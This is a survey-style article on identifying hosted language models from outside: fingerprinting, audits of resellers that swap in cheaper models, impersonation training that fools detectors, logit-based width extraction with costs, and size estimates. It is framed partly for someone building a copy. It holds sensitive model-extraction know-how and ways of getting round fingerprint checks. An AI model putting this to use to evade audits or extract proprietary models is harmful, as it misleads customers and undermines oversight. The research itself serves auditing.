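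Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from one service, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the other, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. In the simplest case, $k$ is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose one service answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, while the other gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the first service match with probability 0.58, two from the second with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The statistic is therefore $0.58 + 0.50 - 1.00 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the two services had the same probabilities.

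With a limited number of answers, some difference will appear by chance. To estimate how much, one can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the test rejects the claim that the services give the same distribution of answers. Failing to reject doesn't prove that they run the same model, because the samples may have been too small or the prompts badly chosen.

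Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the error rates of both approaches on six services they set up with known models. Three ran the models they claimed. The other three replaced GPT-5 with the much smaller GLM-4-9B, Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine service in 3% of decisions and missed a replacement in 5%. Model equality testing had a similar false-alarm rate of 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of the replacements. Zhang and colleagues think it misses more because a substitute can produce answers statistically close to those of the claimed model.

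Model equality testing is also poorly suited to picking one model out of many. When *AdaptPrint* used it to pick from 27 candidates, the right model ranked first only 7.5% of the time, mainly because many candidates received the same score.

### Fingerprints from a single word

Even short answers to questions unrelated to the model can be distinctive. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at answering randomly, and each has its own pattern. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53. GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

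There were ten tasks in four languages, and Bruckner repeated each combination 30 times for most models and 15 times for the most expensive ones. He compared the resulting distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model outputs "heads" 90% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15. Averaged over all tasks and languages, the median divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

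Someone checking a claimed identity has to choose how much two sets of answers can differ and still count as a match. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At the threshold where these two errors are equally common, Bruckner reports an error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. The eight-combination check requires about 120 one-word answers, and the study of 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

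An error rate of 7.3% is good for checking a single claim but less good for identifying an unknown model. If a model were compared with the other 164 at that threshold, about 12 of them would count as matches. Bruckner found that the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% expected by chance.

The method also applies less widely than the number of models suggests. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, because they produce their one-word answers by a different process. He also set the system prompt, which told the model to answer in one word. An outsider using a finished chat product can't set the system prompt, and the operator's own instructions may change the answers.

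### How much a system prompt can hide

System prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between published accuracy figures. *AdaptPrint* tested LLMmap on 12 models behind 18 configurations, many with system prompts several times longer than those borrowed from LLMmap's own study. LLMmap picked the right model out of 27 candidates 36.6% of the time. This rose to 57.4% when the reference collection included answers under the other system prompts, although that test also had only 12 candidates. *AdaptPrint* was evaluating a competitor's tool, and on newer models, but its results suggest that LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy doesn't carry over to heavily customised services.

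Specialised services can also refuse the questions as off-topic, since a shopping assistant, for example, rarely needs to discuss its training data. A filter for off-topic requests flagged 133 of the 144 combinations of LLMmap question and service.

*AdaptPrint* asks the service and every candidate the same question from the service's own field, rather than asking them about themselves. It then gives the candidates the beginning of the service's answer and compares their continuations with the rest of that answer. Finally, it asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange included. The service's answer already reflects any hidden system prompt, so giving a candidate part of that answer makes its starting point more similar to the service's. The method chooses a candidate by scoring how close the answers are in meaning and how many short word sequences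 they share.

A small experiment in the same paper supports the idea. Four open-weight models each produced 50 answers under a system prompt for a technical assistant. Each model generally assigned a higher probability to its own answers than the other three did.

With three starting questions, the method put the right model first in 80.6% of the 216 tests and among the top five in 92.1%. With only one, it put the right model first in 56% to 66%. It did worst on Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, whose long answers shared a smaller proportion of their word sequences with the service's answers. Correcting for length got 13 of that model's 18 cases right but reduced accuracy across all models to 32.4%. The only evidence from a real service comes from one chatbot on the platform Poe, which already disclosed its model, GPT-4o-mini. The method also assumes that the same model answers throughout, which is not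 true of services that switch between models.

### Recognising a model's relatives

Many services run a fine-tuned derivative, a model trained further for a particular purpose. Whether fingerprinting can trace a derivative to its parent depends on how much the additional training changed. Pasquini and colleagues compared five derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was a version whose developers had removed its refusals of harmful requests, since it answered most other questions as before. The most distant was UltraMedical, which was trained on medical data. Its answers named OpenAI as its developer, and its refusals were worded differently from the original's.

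*AdaptPrint* had some success with two other derivatives of the same Llama model, one trained on reasoning, code and mathematics and the other on medicine. It ranked the parent first in 8 of 12 tests. But the tests used only those two models, each at six sampling settings, so they are weak evidence about derivatives in general.

In Bruckner's larger collection, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base model, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented Llama derivative, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can erase the signs of a model's origin.

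He also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, had a divergence of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about as close as two samples from a single model normally are. He presents this as a statistical finding rather than an accusation. Similar training data might in principle explain the similarity, though the divergence is very small for two unrelated models.

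Someone choosing a starting point for a copy may only need to trace a derivative to its parent. LLMmap's confusion of Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Smaug counts as an error in its accuracy figure, but an outsider would download closely related weights with either answer.

### What audits of real services found

Fingerprinting has mainly been used in practice to check companies that resell access to other developers' models. Bruckner reports that Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's original weights. Changing the numerical precision or using a different model can cause such a difference.

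Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. Using LLMmap with an updated collection of models, they found that 11 of the 24 combinations (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. If all 24 had served the advertised model, the 3% false-alarm rate from the controlled test would have produced fewer than one mismatch on average.

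The mismatches vary in seriousness. Seven of the 11 pointed to another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other four pointed to small open-weight models, including GLM-4-9B instead of GPT-5 on two of the services. A hidden system prompt added by the reseller could also have caused some mismatches, and the controlled test doesn't show how often that would happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution rather than proof.

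Model equality testing found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons with the official services. Its results often agreed with LLMmap's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. LLMmap recognised the model on all three resellers, but the official version scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions and the resold versions about 37%. Equality testing found no difference on competition mathematics, but it found differences for all three resellers on two sets of harmful requests. The resellers may have been running the right model with different settings or an additional filter, although the audit didn't establish the cause. Knowing the model's name would not be enough to reproduce such a service's behaviour.

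Bruckner found similar differences among ordinary hosting companies. Across 34 pairs of services offering the same model, the median divergence within a pair was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for repeated samples from a single service. Ten of the pairs diverged more than the most similar 5% of comparisons between different models. A fingerprint taken from one host may therefore not match the same model on another.

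### When the service imitates another model

All of these methods are less reliable if the operator is being deceptive. The easiest deception is to put a false name in the system prompt, which LLMmap partly withstands because it doesn't depend on the name alone. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studied a more serious deception, in which the operator trains a cheap model to answer identification questions as an expensive model would.

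LLMmap misidentified the trained models in 76% to 95% of tests when they imitated a larger model from their own family. Before the training, the rate was between 4% and 12%. LLMmap identified a 2-billion-weight Gemma as the 7-billion-weight version in 95% of tests, and recognised the real 7-billion-weight version in 92%. Imitating a model from another family succeeded in only 0% and 6% of tests in the two combinations tried. Cross-family imitation did work against another fingerprinting method, which classifies the style of ordinary answers and accepted the same kinds of impostor more than 95% of the time.

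Model equality testing was harder to fool, with success rates between 23% and 60% within a model family. But Phi-3-mini passed as Phi-3-medium in 43% of tests even without training, so part of the problem was that the test couldn't reliably tell the two models apart. All the models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and nobody knows how well the results apply to the largest hosted models.

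Zhang, Li and Wang also tested whether the imitators had become more capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the small Gemma scored 37.9% before training and 38.1% after, while the model it imitated scored 58.7%.

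## Can an outsider work out how large the model is?

Asking the model is the least reliable way to learn its size, which is the number of its weights, also called parameters. The model uses its weights to calculate an answer but cannot count them, so if it states its size correctly, the figure came from its training data or its system prompt.

Suppose a 70-billion-weight model has learned to state its size, and its developer then deletes a tenth of its layers. If the model still works, it will probably keep answering "70 billion".

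Training is unlikely to teach a closed model its own size. As with names, pretraining text mostly contains the sizes of older models, such as the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3. Post-training could add the correct figure, but a company that keeps it secret has little reason to do so. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and Google withheld the size of PaLM 2.

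Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the sizes that models state with their real sizes. To learn a model's size, an outsider has to measure something that depends on it.

### Recovering the width from the scores

Before it scores the next token, a model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden vector. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, or width, and larger models usually have a larger one. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for each possible token:

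$$z = W h$$

The result $z$ contains the logits, and there are far more of them than there are numbers in $h$. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The logits therefore can't vary freely, and an outsider can work out the width from their pattern.

Take a toy model with five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of two. For a hidden vector $(a, b)$, let the last layer produce the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a-b$ and $2a+b$. Three prompts might give:

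| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that each logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. For token E, $2 \times 7 - 4 = 10$. The list for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two lists. If the model had a hidden dimension of three, the third list would normally not be a combination of the first two.

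The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a combination of the others. If $Q$ contains the logits for many prompts and $H$ the corresponding hidden vectors, then $Q = WH$, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed the hidden dimension and, with enough varied prompts, normally equals it.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. Their estimate was within one dimension of the true width for five of six open-weight models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

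No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$ pushed it into the top five, next to the token $R$ that would otherwise have come first. The two reported log-probabilities, $y_i$ and $y_R$, contain the same unknown normalising term, which disappears on subtraction:

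$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

If $B$ is 12, $y_R$ is −1.3 and $y_i$ is −0.3, then the logit of $R$ is 11 higher than that of $i$. Repeating this for every other token gives all the logits relative to that of $R$, which is enough to find the width.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models as they stood in January 2024, and confirmed that the recovered width was right each time:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
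|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

At OpenAI's request, the researchers didn't publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. They recovered the last layer of ada and babbage almost exactly, though only up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, so it fell far short of copying a model.

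These results are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. One defence Carlini and colleagues had proposed was to stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities. This alone would have made the attack about ten times as expensive without preventing it, because an outsider could still raise a token's bias until the model produced it, and work out the logits from the amount required.

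Most commercial APIs now return at most the log-probability of the generated token and no longer let customers bias the logits, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### What the restricted APIs still reveal

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision, a method for these APIs that uses single log-probabilities and response times. It samples many replies to each of up to 20,000 prompts at a high temperature, and each reply adds one token's log-probability to a table. After enough repetitions, some tokens have appeared under most of the prompts. The method discards prompts and tokens with missing entries and estimates the width from the rest of the table, much as the older attack did.

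Estimating the width this way requires an enormous number of queries, because the number of shared tokens has to exceed the width. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. To estimate the width to within 30% of its true value, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the older attack.

Width alone doesn't determine size, because a model can also have more layers. For a model built like Meta's Llama, Ellis and colleagues use a formula that is approximately

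$$P \approx 2Vd + L\left(2 + 2r + 3f\right)d^2$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, $V$ the number of possible tokens, $d$ the width and $L$ the number of layers. The ratios $r$ and $f$ describe the inside of each layer. For Llama 3 8B, $V = 128{,}256$, $d = 4{,}096$, $L = 32$, $r = 0.25$ and $f = 3.5$, so $P$ is 8.0 billion. With 64 layers of the same width, $P$ would be 15.0 billion.

To estimate the number of layers, NightVision measures how long the service takes to process prompts of different lengths. For long prompts, the time $T$ roughly follows

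$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $\ell$ is the prompt's length in tokens. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from timing open models with known numbers of layers. If a service runs the target on hardware twice as fast as expected, a plain calculation with this formula gives half the true number of layers. The researchers describe an extension for different hardware, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates across varied serving environments.

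The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. Its estimates of width had an average error of 23% and were exact for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size had average errors of about 53%, assuming the width was already known. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. When NightVision's own width estimates were used for the larger models, the average error in total size was about 65%.

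With a 65% error, a 30-billion-weight model could be estimated at 10 billion weights or 50 billion. An estimate this rough might still distinguish a small hosted model from a medium-sized one. But the largest hosted models probably have many times more weights than any model in the test, and NightVision's accuracy on them is unknown.

An outsider can see an API's price and speed even if it returns only text, and can use the speed to estimate the maximum number of weights the model uses per token. To generate a token, a server has to read those weights from memory. If a server can read 8 terabytes per second and generates 80 tokens per second for one user, it can read at most 100 gigabytes per token, which is 100 billion weights at one byte each. The limit doubles to 200 billion if the operator has compressed each weight to half a byte, and doubles again if the server uses a technique that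 produces two tokens for each pass through the weights.

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated model sizes from prices, speeds and assumed hardware running costs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of two or more, because an outsider doesn't know the hardware, the numerical precision or how many customers' requests a server processes together. Prices also include a profit margin, so a company can double its price without changing the model.

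### Testing a model on rare facts

Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, proposed estimating a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can reproduce. Earlier research had found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. A model therefore needs more weights to store more facts of this kind.

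We can learn almost nothing about a model's size by applying this limit literally. The answers to Li's 1,400 questions, at 9 bits each, would fit into about 6,300 weights. The questions are useful because they sample a much larger body of rare facts. The size estimate comes from comparing a model's score with the scores of open models whose sizes are public.

The questions have seven levels of difficulty, with 200 at each level. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or a place. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li set the difficulty levels with six reference models of increasing capability, placing a question at the level of the first model that answered it correctly. He then fitted a line to the open models' scores:

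$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Here $A$ is the overall score and $N$ is the number of weights in billions. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, $\alpha$ was 0.147, so a tenfold increase in size added 14.7 percentage points. Solving for $N$ gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. Because the scale is logarithmic, one extra percentage point raises the estimated size by 17%.

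The revised version used 93 open models and reported an $R^2$ of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in their scores. That figure makes the estimates sound more precise than they are. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, a factor of almost 12,000, so the line can fit very well overall and still be off by a factor of three for individual models.

Li gives a 90% prediction interval of about 3.2 times in either direction. With the factor rounded to three, an estimate of 600 billion weights means anything from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. Qwen3 235B, the 1-trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 and the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro fall inside that range. Some errors are larger. When Li left models out of the first version's calibration and estimated their sizes, Nvidia's 70-billion-weight Nemotron came out at about 490 billion and Meta's 109-billion-weight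 Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion.

Refusals cause much of the error in these size estimates. In the revised version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 51.1%. On the fifth level of difficulty, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The revised line rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so the scores, taken literally, would make the older model about 22 times as large as the newer one. Li thinks that most of the gap comes from refusals, and recommends treating the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. A web search behind the API would raise the estimate instead, because the service could answer questions without storing the facts in its weights.

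### How the ten-trillion estimate fell apart

The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two forum users, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that a model's score on a difficulty level could fall below zero, but the code changed negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and made the line climb too slowly at the top. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, often because several people shared a name.

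Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion weights to around 1.5 trillion. Removing the floor alone widened the prediction interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7. The critics present the lower estimate as evidence that the result depends too heavily on scoring choices, and don't claim that it is right.

Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days and published it without outside review. He listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of reference models. He concluded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and corrects many of the questions. This doesn't settle the disagreement,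 because the original questions scored without a penalty still give an estimate of 7.6 trillion for GPT-5.5.

A better fit to open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a smaller penalty, which raised $R^2$ to 0.925, above the original paper's 0.917, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too low to them. Different fitted lines can agree across the sizes of the open models and diverge beyond them. Only a few of the open models have a trillion weights or more, so the largest estimates are mostly extrapolation.

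One of Li's results held up in all the critics' tests. Among 96 open models released between 2023 and April 2026, newer models did no better on the rare facts than older ones of the same size. Scores on reasoning tests have risen quickly at a given size, by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Rare facts are therefore a better basis than reasoning scores for estimating size, even if the estimates are rough.

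### Wrong answers that two models share

The same questions can help to show whether two models are related. There are many possible wrong years for the opening of an obscure bridge, so two unrelated models seldom choose the same one. Li takes the hard questions that both models answered wrongly and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both answered wrongly}}$$

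Refusals don't count toward the similarity score. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro had a similarity of 0.56, while the median for models from different companies was zero. Li interprets a value of at least 0.30, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign of shared weights. Values between 0.10 and 0.30 suggest a common ancestor or distillation, and lower values suggest separate training. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 had a similarity of 0.23, which fits continued training of the same model.

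These ratios come from small samples, with only nine questions behind the 0.89 similarity between Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A faulty answer key could also make unrelated models look alike, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 against GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and it can't share weights with all of them. Li attributes these scores to Baidu training it on a mixture of other models' outputs. A high similarity is a useful clue to a model's relatives, but it isn't enough to identify its base model.

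### Completing famous books

Most models are trained on *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible many times over, and larger models memorise more of them. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this to calculate a minimum size for a model. The method gives the model 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 famous texts and checks whether it produces the next word. It also uses four obscure texts to measure how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised.

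Each model's results form a list of 444 numbers. Nikolić used principal component analysis, a way of finding the direction in which data vary most, to reduce each list to a single number $z$. For 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion weights, size followed

$$\hat{N} = 41.18 \, e^{0.62 z}$$

in billions of weights, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When he left each model out of the calibration in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the truth. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. Another test compares the target with each of the 19 models, text by text, to see which ones it clearly beats. The final bound is whichever of the two results is higher.

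All 19 of those models were dense, meaning they use every weight for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which divide part of the network into blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Nikolić found no fixed relation between the total size of such models and their performance on the texts, so he offers only a lower bound on their size.

The bound was below the true size for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested, though often far below it. It ranged from 11% of the true size for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The WizardLM bound held only because the method halves its estimate, which was 302 billion weights for a model with 176 billion. Even after 16 successes, the bound could still be too high for as many as one model in six.

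Nikolić's bounds for closed models can be compared with the estimates in the first version of Li's paper:

| Model | Li's first estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.8–15.6 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.6–5.1 trillion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 trillion | 0.3–3.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion | 0.2–2.1 trillion | 111 billion |
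| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 billion | 22–194 billion | 49 billion |

The figures are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because almost any large model would satisfy a bound of 111 billion. The comparison is more informative for Claude Haiku 4.5. If both methods are right, the bound rules out the lower part of the interval and leaves 49 to 194 billion.

The test uses 123,000 prompts but only a few million tokens, so it costs far less than NightVision. Its main practical limitation is that the model must answer without reasoning first. Nikolić left out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro because he couldn't turn their reasoning off. A model that refuses to continue famous texts for copyright reasons would also seem smaller than it is.

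### What a size estimate is worth

Someone choosing a local model to train as a stand-in is limited first by her own hardware. At one byte per weight, a 200-billion-weight model needs 200 gigabytes of memory just for the weights, and a 1.8-trillion-weight model needs 1.8 terabytes. If she can only train a model with 8 billion weights, it hardly matters which of these sizes the target is.

If she can afford a larger model, she has to distinguish total from active weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights in total but uses about 22 billion for each token. It needs enough memory for all 235 billion, but its computation per token is closer to that of a dense 22-billion-weight model. Li found that total size predicted a mixture-of-experts model's score on rare facts better than active size did, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. Speed depends more on the active weights, so a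 fast model that scores unusually well on rare facts is probably a mixture of experts.

A stand-in with 22 billion weights in total might match such a target's speed, but it would probably reproduce fewer rare facts. On Li's revised line, the difference between 22 and 235 billion weights corresponds to about 16 percentage points. The copier could partly make up for the missing facts by letting the stand-in look them up in a database.

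A rough estimate is most useful when fingerprinting has pointed to a model family but not a particular member. Llama 3.1 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. With Li's interval, an estimate of 70 billion covers 22 to 224 billion, which rules out the smallest and the largest. The 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 are too close in size to be told apart this way.

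## How much of a model's behaviour can be learned from its own description?

Someone who knows the target's family and rough size still doesn't know how it behaves. They could ask the target, which might reply that it tries to be helpful, keeps its answers short and changes its mind only for good reasons. How useful this reply is depends on how the model came to generate it.

When a model says "I aim to be helpful", it is usually reciting text that the developer used in training. A question such as "If I gave you this puzzle, would your answer be an even number?" requires the model to predict its own output. A model may also report a habit that no training text described. For example, a model trained on thousands of risky bets may call itself risk-seeking. A recitation can be accurate even if the model has no information about itself, but accurate predictions and reports of undescribed habits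 are harder to explain without such information.

### Reciting a text from training

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about Claude's character and values, titled "Soul overview". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes Weiss's account of having the model generate the text ten more times and finding only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. Weiss concluded that the text came from training, not the system prompt.

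Repetition alone couldn't show that the document was real, since some models repeat a false name just as consistently. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that she considered the recovered versions largely faithful but not perfectly accurate.

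Anthropic published the full document, which it calls Claude's constitution, on 21 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens. *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (WinBuzzer, 2025) gives a length of about 14,000 tokens for the text that Weiss recovered, so that text was at most two fifths as long. Claude didn't necessarily leave out the rest, because Anthropic was still revising the document when Askell confirmed it. Her statement shows that the recovered text had a real source, but not that every sentence in it was right.

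A model can recite pages of its developer's guidance without having them in its prompt. But Claude's constitution describes the behaviour that Anthropic wanted. Its instruction that Claude regard itself as a "genuinely novel entity" would help someone imitate how Claude talks about itself, but the document doesn't show how often Claude follows the guidance. Anthropic has also released the constitution for anyone to use, so a copier no longer has to recover it from the model.

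### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn from its behaviour. They described a task to the model and asked for one property of the answer it would give, such as the second character. In a separate conversation, they gave it the task and checked the prediction. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the best prediction for the second character is "a", which is right 70% of the time.

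Without special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The main comparison was with a second model trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly in 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly in 49.4% of cases and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly in 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

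Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is good evidence that the predictions didn't come only from memorised facts about the earlier model.

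The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. In their example, it completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and reads off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the trained models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, since they would have had to simulate a long text before generating any of it. The advantage also disappeared when predicting whether a model would change its answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", a habit that matters more in practice. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

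An outsider gains little from a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. If she can only send prompts, she can't train the target to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues point out that one could simply run the model on the task instead. Their results also suggest that observing a model is more informative than asking it about itself. After training on GPT-4o's behaviour, Llama predicted GPT-4o slightly better (36.6%) than GPT-4o predicted itself without training (32.6%), although the two figures are for slightly different versions of GPT-4o.

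Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each might predict itself best for reasons other than introspection. They wanted to compare each model with a near-twin. For pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured a model's preference directly from its probabilities:

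$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, then compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. If a model can inspect its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage. An OLMo-2 model's answers matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point about as well as they matched its own.

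These models were not trained to predict their own behaviour, and neither were most hosted models that an outsider might question. If the result applies more widely, an outsider could learn as much about the target from a closely related downloadable model as from the target's own account.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a different weakness in tests where a model predicts labels computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so a correct prediction didn't require access to the model's internals. When the researchers used random labels to remove the labels' connection with the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

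Researchers still disagree about whether language models can introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a benchmark on which frontier models appear to have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that models have measurable but far from perfect skill at predicting their own behaviour. In one example, two models predicted that an edit to the prompt wouldn't change their answer, but it changed from 623 to 622. Someone copying a model can use a correct prediction whether or not it came from introspection, but the clearest successes so far involve short answers, which she could collect directly.

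### Reporting habits that training only showed

Models sometimes describe habits they could only have picked up from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three experiments that Betley and colleagues introduced in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained one model to make risky economic choices, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word. None of the models was trained to describe its habit.

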